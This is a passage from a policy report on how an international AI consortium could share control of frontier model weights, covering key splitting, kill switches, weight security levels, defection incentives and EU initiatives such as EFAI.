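Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to avoid computers that non-members own or host, because the provider could read data, tamper with a model or cut off access. They add that better security hardware might one day make foreign computers safer to use. Most members would have no core facility of their own, so they would face the same risks from the members that host one. The *Blueprint* assumes, for illustration, that the partnership would license its models. If a licence came with a copy of the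 weights, each member would be protected from the host, but spies would have many more sites from which to steal them.

### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, the project encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so every founder would share control of the model without holding a usable copy.

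The practical way to do this is to encrypt the weights and split the key, the secret number that decrypts them, among the founders. A trillion weights might fill two terabytes, while a strong key takes up 32 bytes. Each founder could then store its share of the key and a full copy of the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.

Cutting the key into nine pieces would work badly, because the founders would need every piece and each piece would reveal part of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Here is a small version in which any two of three members can recover the secret. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

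1. The secret is 7. A trusted computer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and forms the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0.
2. The computer works out one point for each member. At *x* = 1 the line gives 10. At *x* = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at *x* = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The shares are therefore 10, 2 and 5.
3. The computer hands out the shares and erases the line.
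4. Members 1 and 2 later combine their shares. The slope between their points is 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

By itself, member 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so member 1 has learned nothing about the secret, and more computing power would not help.

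For six of nine founders, the computer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

It also replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Six points determine the curve and therefore the secret *s*, while five points fit every possible secret equally well.

The members can also change the shares without changing the key. Adding 2*x* to the line in the small example gives 7 + 5*x*, and the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. If member 3 leaves with the old share of 5 and obtains member 1's new share, the two points give 10 instead of the key, 7. This protects the key only if the remaining members destroy their old shares.

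If the key were split equally, six allies could unlock the model against American wishes, although no major vote could pass without the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States. Washington would probably demand a second lock that only it could open. But then the allies couldn't use their stored copies if the United States seized the data centres, which is the situation Forethought designed the scheme for.

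### When the model has to run

A split key protects the weights only while they are stored. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone must decrypt them inside a machine located in some country. Once six founders have entered their shares of the key, the host country has a working model on its own territory, and it can send in troops and cut the site's outside cables. RAND (2024) lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among 38 ways to steal weights. It also warns that weights will be much harder for developers to protect in countries whose security services act against organisations on their own soil.

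Chips that decrypt data only inside the processor would slow a host that tried to take the weights. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attack.

The problem is worse during training. The weights change at every step, so the country with the training site has the newest model in usable form for weeks or months before there is a finished file to encrypt. The other countries must also trust whoever encrypts it to delete the original and the key. Under Forethought's plan, the developer would probably be an American company.

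Members could split the running model instead. A neural network works in layers, each of which passes its results to the next, so Britain could run the first half and Canada the second, and neither would have the complete model. But the signal would have to cross the Atlantic and back for every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. At about 70 milliseconds per round trip, the model could add only about 14 tokens a second to each answer, which is very slow for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it replies. A host could also seize its half and try to retrain the other.

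NATO has faced a version of the host problem since the 1950s. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several allied countries, and in a war some allied pilots would drop them. American officials formally have custody in peacetime. Members of Congress who visited European bases in 1960 found allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs, and little more than an armed American soldier to stop anyone from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons, and the United States kept the codes.

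During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik, a base where the United States is widely believed to store such bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. No one is known to have tried to take a bomb. Anyone who tried would have needed time to defeat the lock or rebuild the weapon, during which the United States could have responded. A consortium's encrypted backup would be at least as hard to use as a locked bomb, but soldiers who seized a model that was already running would not have to defeat a lock.

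Legal ownership gives a distant member little protection. In the 1970s the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its contracts but later asked for its share of the uranium, which France refused to supply. When the two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, Iran got its money back but no uranium.

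### Kill switches and deadlock

Forethought's second safeguard against an American takeover is kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could use. But its draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split encryption. The treaty requires half the computing to be in the United States and the other half to be in "a Founding Member country or countries", which, read literally, could also mean the United States.

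A switch could send the chips a command to shut down, but a host could cut the cable before the command arrived. A safer design makes the chips stop unless the founders renew their permission, perhaps once a week, so a host that cut the cable could no longer run the model on them. The host could still try to replace the parts that check the permission, or copy the weights before anyone noticed and run them on other chips. Switches are therefore most useful against a host with few chips of its own, and less useful against the United States, which has the most.

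Kill switches create a danger of their own. If each founder could shut the system down alone, nine governments would have a means of extortion, and a hacker who could not steal the model might still be able to turn it off. Suppose that each switch has a 2% chance a year of being used wrongly, whether by an official, a thief or a faulty alarm, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is

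1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

If two founders had to act together, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. That figure assumes the switches are independent, which is optimistic because a flaw in them could let the same hacker use several. The allies would give up very little, since the United States would still have to win over seven of the other eight founders to prevent a shutdown.

Shared control can also lead to deadlock. If six of nine founders must agree to decrypt the model, any four can keep it locked after a power cut or block a new version. If six must also renew permission every week, four can shut the model down by withholding renewal. That might be reasonable for an experimental superintelligence, but it would be reckless for a model that runs hospitals. The consortium could instead let the last approved version keep running during a dispute while suspending training and new releases.

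Intelsat's founders could break some deadlocks because they needed fewer votes after 60 days. But the number of key shares needed to decrypt the weights would not fall with time. To lower it, the consortium's founders would have to prepare a second set of shares with a lower threshold and trust somebody to release them on the right day. They would also have to keep their own shares safe. RAND's strictest security standard forbids any back door for recovering lost keys, so if four founders lost their shares, nobody could use any of the encrypted copies.

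### What it takes to keep out spies

RAND grades the protection of weights by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, control over every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
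| 4 | Most operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

A consortium with a model worth stealing would need security level 5. Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a task force writing a standard for that level, describe the attack it must withstand as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a government's existing spy network. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a leading state.

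Developers are still far from having adequate security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which keeps out criminals but not skilled government hackers. If Forethought's project hired either company, it would have the same weakness.

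The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard would put the weights in windowless, shielded rooms inside a network with no outside connection. Two specially vetted people would have to be present at all times, and programmers could not write code interactively in those rooms. Thiergart and colleagues stress that companies have to plan such buildings and chips years in advance. A new consortium would have one advantage here, because it could design its first data centre this way while its competitors had to convert theirs. But the rules would also slow its researchers, which is a serious drawback for a consortium that starts behind its competitors.

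Strong security also conflicts with training a model across several countries. The draft would keep each protected set of weights in one building and physically limit how quickly data can leave. At one megabit a second, a thief would need about six months to send out a two-terabyte model. Sites that train a model together need to exchange files of that size quickly and often, so they would have to send encrypted disks by courier. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible.

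Serving the public also makes the weights harder to protect, because the model needs some connection to outside customers. RAND said in 2024 that developers would need new hardware to serve customers at security level 5. A closed research site like MAGIC could therefore reach that level sooner than an Airbus for AI that sold its model to hospitals and banks.

### More members, more spies?

The risk of theft depends more on how many people can reach the weights than on how many governments sit on the board. Suppose each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Keeping two guardians on duty around the clock takes about ten people, so the yearly risk at one site would be about 1%. Nine sites, one for each founder, would need 90 people and raise the risk to nearly 9%. At a company that let 300 engineers reach the weights, it would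 be 26%. These probabilities are invented, and a rule that nobody may work alone should reduce them, but they show that a multinational project with one small site could be safer than a national company with loose rules. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

International staffing also requires each partner to trust the others' vetting, which this calculation leaves out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, came to the Manhattan Project with the British mission, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. His arrest in 1950 damaged talks about renewing nuclear cooperation between the two countries. But Theodore Hall, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos, was an American, so the project would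 have leaked even without foreign partners.

The closest precedent for a multinational AI developer is Urenco, which enriches uranium. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their work on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant translating West German centrifuge designs into Dutch. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him, but Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975. He took knowledge of the designs and of the companies that supplied the parts, which Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

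The partnership created part of this opening, because the Dutch needed a translator to share designs with West Germany. Khan also got in through a subcontractor, whose security was too weak for such valuable secrets. An AI consortium would have many such contractors, including chip suppliers, builders and companies that adapt its models.

An AI spy might not need to steal the weights, just as Khan didn't need to steal a centrifuge. A later RAND report finds that the techniques developers use to build models are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A consortium can lock its weights in one room, but researchers from every member country will need to know how the model works. The *Blueprint* proposes regularly sharing research findings among members, which gives countries a good reason to join but also makes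 a leak more likely.

Urenco later found a partial solution. It helped to supply enrichment plants in the United States and France with "black box" centrifuges, which the operators could run without learning how to make them. An AI consortium could similarly let most members use the model while a small group handled its design. That would protect the secrets, but the other members would have much less than an equal share in the project.

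Governments also have defences that a company can't buy. They can share classified warnings, investigate applicants more thoroughly and threaten states that steal the weights. In the survey behind *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the most important measure. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for level 5.

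However, one capable government can supply most of this. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level in the United States that needs no foreign partners. The argument that a consortium could fund better defence is therefore strongest for middle powers, whose separate security services would struggle to protect nine national laboratories but might manage to protect one shared site. The argument weakens quickly if every member insists on its own site.

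### How long custody is worth paying for

The value of guarding a model depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally good one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, on hacking tasks. The model performed about as well as closed models that Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

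Distillation also lets competitors learn from a model's outputs without access to its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, this way over millions of requests. Level 5 security around the weights would do little to prevent this if the consortium sold access to the public.

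MAGIC would need the strongest possible security for its weights, because it would have the only advanced models in the world and a theft would end its monopoly. A consortium of middle powers six months behind the frontier would need far less, because spies would gain little by stealing a model when they could download one nearly as good. The consortium could therefore publish its weights and spend the security budget on training.

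Publishing a model's weights would also let every member keep a copy that no host could seize or switch off. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The members would still have to guard each new model until they had tested it, because they could not recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous. A member without enough chips would still have to run its copy in someone else's data centre.

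## Access for non-members and the risk of defection

Most countries would not be founding members of any of these consortia, and some founders might later leave. The proposals differ widely in what they would offer non-members.

| Plan | What outsiders get | What they must do | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Cheap hosted access, AI trade, free equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty | Refrain from frontier training and from attacking members | Unclear |
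| MAGIC | Nothing until they sign, but any state may sign | Sign the treaty and enforce the ban | Only as members |
| Leicht | Guaranteed access, one rung below members | Help to pay for the project | Not fully |
| Public AI Company | Base models that anyone can download | Nothing | No |
| The *Blueprint* | Possibly a research partnership | For the founders to decide | For the founders to decide |

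Forethought's draft treaty sets out the most detailed terms. Countries in good standing would get a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define, and a promise that AI would not be used to persecute people. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade. However, non-members could use only the models that the project chose to offer them, and the draft lists the right to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership, so a non-member that kept every rule might still be unable to build a fallback system.

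Hausenloy and colleagues make no separate offer to cooperative non-members. MAGIC's scientific results, such as new medicines, would cost almost nothing to share with one more member. In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that researchers could use remotely under supervision.

Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes an Airbus for AI that would make its base models freely available. The policy brief by Tan and colleagues is less definite, because each national entity would decide whether to become a public utility, which would have to offer everyone affordable hosted access. A regulator could make the utility's return on new investments conditional on publishing the resulting weights.

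### Dividing a tenth of the equity

Forethought would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If *N* countries qualify, with a total population of *P*, a country of *p* people receives

5%/*N* + 5% × *p*/*P*.

Suppose that 190 countries qualify and contain nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people. The table shows what Bhutan and India would receive if the project made a $1 trillion profit in a year and paid out all of it.

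| | Population | Share of equity | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | 800,000 | 0.027% | $268 million | $335 |
| India | 1.48 billion | 0.918% | $9.2 billion | $6 |

Bhutan's payment would be worth roughly 8% of its annual output, and India's about 0.2%. The formula gives the largest payments, relative to output, to countries that could not build a frontier model anyway. China would receive about $8.8 billion, but Abecassis and colleagues report that it was expected to spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

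The payment is not guaranteed either. The draft's list of major decisions does not include prices or dividends, so the United States could apparently set them with its simple majority. If the project sold its services to members at cost, it would have no profit to share.

### Would good standing hold anyone back?

A country keeps its good standing if it has "verifiably" not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member, including by hacking. The draft does not explain how inspectors would verify this in countries that never joined. The limit is also too high to prevent racing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a tenth of the limit. A country with equally good methods could therefore match those models and still collect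 its dividend.

Access is also a weak deterrent to theft. Suppose that a stolen model is worth *S* to a country, that continued good standing is worth *A*, and that the members catch the thief with probability *q*. Stealing pays if

*S* > *qA*.

Strong security would do more to prevent theft than generous terms. If members could prove only one theft in five, good standing would have to be worth five times as much as the stolen model to deter theft. Members would also need a two-thirds vote to punish the thief, who by then would have its own copy and less need for hosted access.

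The terms work better on countries that are undecided about starting a frontier programme. For a government that would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to get a mediocre model, cheap access to a good one is attractive, and losing AI-related trade would be seriously damaging. Many middle powers are in this position, but China probably is not.

Another problem is that countries may choose not to join. Under Forethought's plan, a country can get cheap access and free equity without investing anything, so many would do better by staying out. This matters little for safety if they refrain from frontier training, but it leaves members to fund the project. MAGIC gives non-members nothing, but it lets countries join at any time, which also encourages them to hold out. A country could keep developing its own AI, wait to see whether the laboratory produced anything useful, and then sign. Charging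 late entrants more, as Leicht proposes, would discourage waiting but would also keep out countries that were too poor to join at the start.

### Fairness and enforcement

Forethought supports sharing benefits with outsiders mainly because they would then have less reason to steal model weights, race or provoke a confrontation. It adds in brackets that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives, but this reason favours different recipients from the first.

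The fairness argument applies even to countries that could not cause trouble. Hausenloy and colleagues expect developing countries to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI while having little influence over the companies that build it. A country that bears part of the risk has a claim to part of the benefit, and the claim is stronger if the consortium also forbids that country from developing the technology on its own. On this view, Bhutan deserves its payment, though paying per person would be fairer to Indians.

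Enforcement would direct the money to countries with chips, researchers and capable spy agencies. It would also require members to withhold benefits from people whose governments broke the rules. Withholding chips seems reasonable because the government might use them to train a forbidden model, but withholding a cancer drug that AI helped to discover would punish patients without preventing any training. As AI enters more products, a ban on "AI-related trade" could become a ban on nearly all trade.

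Members might not keep up such a ban against a large country. Nuclear exporters tightened their rules after India tested a bomb in 1974. In 2008 they exempted India because it had become too valuable a customer and partner to shut out, even though it had tested again in 1998 and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A consortium could partly separate the two aims by giving every country medicines and basic hosted access unconditionally, while making access to chips and the most capable models conditional on good behaviour. It would lose some power to punish, but mainly over governments that posed little threat.

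### Promises after the lead

A new consortium needs non-members to keep selling it supplies and to refrain from racing it to build frontier AI. Under Forethought's plan, even Taiwan, a major chip supplier, would start as a non-member. Once the consortium had superintelligence, however, it might need very little from other countries, and they would have few ways to punish it for breaking its commitments. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves for later work the question of whether commitments could be enforced even among members once one of them had gained a decisive advantage, and non-members would be in a weaker position than members to enforce them.

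The most credible benefits are those that outsiders receive before that point and can keep. Published weights are the best example, since nobody can recall them, and chips in a country's own data centre are nearly as good. But a consortium worried about dangerous AI would be least willing to hand these over.

The founders could also train their models to refuse to help attack other countries. Forethought's draft suggests preventing the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. This would reassure outsiders only if they could inspect the training and know that nobody could secretly retrain the model later.

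Abecassis and colleagues rely on the differing interests of an alliance's members. These differences give outsiders some protection against one government's whims, but less when all the members would gain from breaking the same promise, for example by charging outsiders more.

An outsider should therefore value next year's access far more than a share of profits after AGI. It could also limit any promise not to race to one year, and renew it in return for another year of access. This would stop working once the consortium no longer cared whether the outsider raced.

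### A guaranteed service or a vote

A vote in Forethought's project would be nearly worthless to a poor country, because the founders could outvote everyone else. Even if India's free equity carried votes, India would have less than 1% of them.

Intelsat's history also suggests that rules about service can matter more than votes. Under the agreements of 1973, each country had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, while larger users had more influence over the business. Developing countries benefited most clearly from a rule against price discrimination. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where prices would otherwise have been much higher.

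But the rule lasted only while the rich members supported Intelsat, and their interest faded after the Cold War. When they privatised it, a small treaty body remained to supervise the company's obligations to poorly connected countries.

A poor country would gain more from guaranteed service than from a small share of the votes, as long as members could not abolish the guarantee on their own. The treaty could require two thirds of the recipient countries to consent before anyone raised their prices or reduced their access. It would also need to specify how much computing power recipients could use and how soon they would get each new model. Otherwise the consortium could meet the guarantee with an old model on overloaded computers.

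### Buying out a member

Leicht worries that Washington would try to break up a middle-power coalition by making offers to its members one at a time. It could promise a country large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He thinks Britain is the country most likely to qualify for such an offer and doubts that it would refuse. No such coalition exists yet, so this is a forecast.

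Canada, one of the three proposed founders, produces about 9% of their combined output, so its share of the project's $500 billion cost would be $45 billion over four years. If the project has a one-in-four chance of being worth $2 trillion, Canada's stake is also worth $45 billion on average.

Suppose that Canada pays in yearly instalments and would lose its equity if it left. After a year it still owes about $34 billion. Leaving would save that money but forfeit the $45 billion stake, so an American offer worth more than about $11 billion would make leaving profitable. In general, with a chance of success *p*, a stake worth *V* if the project succeeds and remaining payments of *R*, a member gains by leaving if the offer exceeds

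*pV* − *R*.

Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance. If Canada had already paid its whole share, leaving would save it nothing, and an offer to buy it out would have to exceed $45 billion, four times as much as without advance payment.

Forfeited equity is less useful when the project is struggling. If a disappointing first model cut the chance of success to 10%, Canada's stake would be worth $18 billion, barely half of what it still owed after the first year. It would have a financial reason to leave without any American offer. (This leaves out the value of independence, which might keep Canada in, and threats to its trade or security, which might drive it out.)

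Under Forethought's plan, the most dangerous defector would be the United States. The draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The United States would always have at least 52%, so the other members could never pass a vote to enforce the treaty against it.

### How ITER lost a member and got it back

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, has faced both a member's departure and a sudden loss of funding. The United States was an original partner, but Congress ordered the Energy Department to withdraw in 1998, during the design phase. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003), the reasons were the projected cost and how the project was managed. Europe, Russia and Japan carried on, and the National Academies report that they made the technical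 goals slightly less ambitious. In January 2003 President Bush decided that the United States would rejoin the negotiations.

The partners then wrote an agreement that was hard to leave. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), the host could never withdraw, and the other members could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for ten years. A member that left would still owe its share of the construction cost, and one that left after the reactor had started operating would also owe its share of the dismantling cost.

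The ITER agreement took effect in October 2007. About two months later, Congress passed a budget with no money for American contributions to the project's construction. The United States had not withdrawn, and American officials insisted they meant to meet their obligations. But they had to defer cash payments, postpone design work and delay orders for equipment that takes years to make, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*.

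The United States was due to pay about 9% of the total, the same share as Canada's in the example above. CORDIS's *US suspends ITER financial contributions* reported that the other partners would not pay more to make up for the cut. Extra money would not have fully solved the problem, because members supply many of the reactor's parts themselves. If one country delays a part that nobody else is making, the project may have to wait.

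The United States resumed its contributions. By the end of 2023 it had spent more than $2.9 billion on research, design and manufacturing for 12 of ITER's systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It planned to complete that hardware in December 2035.

ITER shows that a joint project can survive the loss of a member with a modest share. But ITER could take decades, so its partners could wait five years for the United States to return, whereas a frontier AI consortium that lost a year's funding might never catch up. Tan and colleagues cite both ITER and Galileo, the European satellite navigation system that budget disputes repeatedly delayed, as warnings about fluctuating political support.

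### Making it costly to leave

A legal ban on leaving does little if a parliament can stop paying. Under ITER's agreement, the other members cannot easily collect unpaid contributions, because a dispute goes to arbitration only if the parties agree. Leicht's plan to commit resources in advance would work better if governments moved the money into a jointly controlled account before construction began. If they only promised to include it in future budgets, they would face the same problem ITER had in 2008.

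However, members that pay in advance and cannot withdraw their money have less power to stop a failing project, and Tan and colleagues want their proposed company to close if it misses its milestones. The founders could discourage defection and still be able to close the project by releasing the money to it in stages. If they closed it together, each would get back its share of whatever remained, but a country that left alone would get nothing.

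A host has more to gain from leaving than other members do, because it can keep the facility. It could rent out AI chips immediately, whereas one country could do little with a half-built fusion reactor. Suppose Finland hosted a third of the chips in Leicht's project and contributed in proportion to its economic output. If it left, it would forfeit equity it had bought for about $6 billion, but it could keep equipment and buildings that had cost about $95 billion.

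Finland is unlikely to steal from the consortium, since it depends on its EU partners for far more than data centres. But the example shows why the penalty for a host that defects should depend on what it holds as well as what it has paid. The consortium could own the chips, spread them over several countries and require each host to leave a large deposit in another member state. These measures would not protect the weights of a model running at a host's site.

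The founders must also decide whether a country that leaves may return. If the other ITER partners had permanently excluded the United States after 1998, they would have lost its later contributions. A consortium could let a former member rejoin at a higher price and without its old equity. This would preserve the penalty for leaving while still giving a new government in that country a reason to rejoin.

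## What governments have done

Speeches praising a joint AI laboratory are easy to make, so commitments that are hard to reverse are a better guide to a government's intentions. Government support can range from mentioning the idea, through commissioning a study, spending money and founding a legal body, to letting other states help decide what happens to the weights of a leading model. By December 2026, seven EU governments had committed money and planned a laboratory. No government is known to have given others a say over the weights of a frontier model.

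| What governments did | When | Furthest step towards a joint frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" | March 2024 | Study |
| The Commission's president compared planned EU data centres to CERN | February 2025 | Mention |
| The EU started RAISE, a pilot scheme for AI in science | November 2025 | Money, but for using AI in research |
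| The EU invited bids for seven AI gigafactories | July 2026 | Money and a legal framework, but for computers |
| 19 EU states backed an industrial AI project | September 2026 | Money, but for industry |
| Leaders of 21 countries called for control of frontier AI | September 2026 | None |
| Nine states signed the Paris Declaration | November 2026 | None |
| Seven EU states launched the European Future AI Initiative | December 2026 | Money and a planned laboratory |

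The scale measures only joint development, so an agreement on testing or inspection would score zero, even though it might do more for safety than a new laboratory.

### From a speech to a call for bids

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, which the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes as an initiative to mobilise €200 billion. Part of the money would pay for the planned AI gigafactories. According to EUbusiness, she called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies develop very large models.

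Most of the €200 billion was somebody else's promise. A group of about 70 companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative said that investors stood ready to put in €150 billion. Communications of the ACM asked EU officials how the search for contributors was going, and they declined to discuss it. The group also turned down an interview. (An American venture capital firm, General Catalyst, leads these European champions.)

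The EU adopted a legal framework for supporting the gigafactories at the start of 2026, and the Commission invited bids on 30 July. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Each of the seven sites would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. But only about €1 billion of the total was committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Much of the rest probably depends on national governments and on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

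Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's requirement for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, or €40,000–50,000 a chip, which is about half of what Leicht budgets for a joint frontier company. Open Future describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand, meaning governments would support the sites largely by being reliable customers.

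The gigafactories would operate very differently from CERN, whose members own the accelerators and let physicists use them without charge. The owners of a gigafactory would rent out its chips, and a company that trained a model there would normally keep the weights. A consortium of states could rent chips there instead of building its own data centre, but it would have to compete for them with the companies that the gigafactories are meant to serve.

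The research council of 2024 became RAISE. The pilot began in November 2025 with about €107 million from the EU's research budget, and in October 2026 the Commission added a scheme for private donations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists the first contributors as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Contributors can give researchers access to models, computing time, software licences, data or training, and must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests.

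The donated support could greatly help a biologist with no budget for AI. It does little for European independence, though, because Nvidia and Google DeepMind's parent company are American and a donor can stop its support. RAISE is a reasonable response to the scientific advisers, but not to CAIRNE or the Centre for Future Generations, which wanted a laboratory that would develop AI itself.

The industrial project of September 2026 is larger. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU states want to direct more than €10 billion into European industrial AI technologies. They are using the legal category of Important Project of Common European Interest, which lets governments subsidise companies more generously than EU competition rules normally allow. Each government usually pays the companies it has chosen, and the companies own the results. This is closer to the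 launch aid behind Airbus than to CERN, except that the companies are not building a single shared product.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026. The Élysée describes it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment in one research laboratory. It is the closest any group of governments has come to the institutions researchers have proposed since 2023.

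The launch coincided with a summit of political and business leaders in Paris. Von der Leyen told them that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News). Eight companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, promised joint projects of their own on chip design, data centres and industrial models. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap with China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the projects' funding plans were not yet final.

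France, Germany and the Commission had planned a project very similar to EFAI for the first quarter of 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes it as a public-private non-profit that would be the best-funded of its kind in the world. EFAI looks like the same project with five more countries. If so, it is more than a year late, because Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the start of operations. According to CFG, the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, reaching the frontier would cost nearly five times as much in spring 2027 as in early 2026.

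#### How much money there is

Telecompaper puts EFAI's initial funding at more than €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports €800 million in private commitments over five years, plus public computing time. A third figure, 100 million GPU-hours a year, comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and this one summarises another outlet's story, so the number deserves some caution.)

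The figures are compatible only if "more than €1 billion" leaves something out or puts a low value on the public computing time. The laboratory would receive 500 million GPU-hours over five years. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier for an H100, that is worth $1 billion, or about €880 million. Adding the private money gives nearly €1.7 billion. To arrive at just over €1 billion, the governments would have to value their computing time at around €0.40 an hour, count only the first year or so of it, or leave it out and add some cash of their own.

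EFAI is small on any of these readings. Juijn and colleagues wanted 3,000 staff and budgeted €500,000 a year for each. EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year, which would employ 320 people at that rate and leave nothing for other expenses. CFG cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI has about a billion, but it may have to last five years.

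#### What the computers could do

A year has 8,760 hours, so the computing allowance is equivalent to

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running all year. That is about a ninth of one gigafactory, and less than half a percent of the three million chips in Leicht's plan. Germany's JUPITER, the largest of Europe's public supercomputers, has about twice as many.

EFAI could do more with these chips than the comparison suggests. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, would use about 70 million of EFAI's H100 hours and leave 30 million for the rest of the year. But the run would take more than eight months on 11,400 chips. If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, a competitor that started the day EFAI finished could match the result with less than a third of the computation.

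This calculation also assumes the hours are on modern chips in one place. If the governments offered Nvidia's older A100s, which are about a third as fast, the run would take more than two years. If they offered time on several national supercomputers, EFAI could not easily combine them for pre-training.

The allowance is much better suited to smaller experiments. Each year it would cover about 140 runs of 10²⁴ operations, or 14 runs ten times that size. That is far more than a university group could run, and enough to test whether many new ideas still work in fairly large models.

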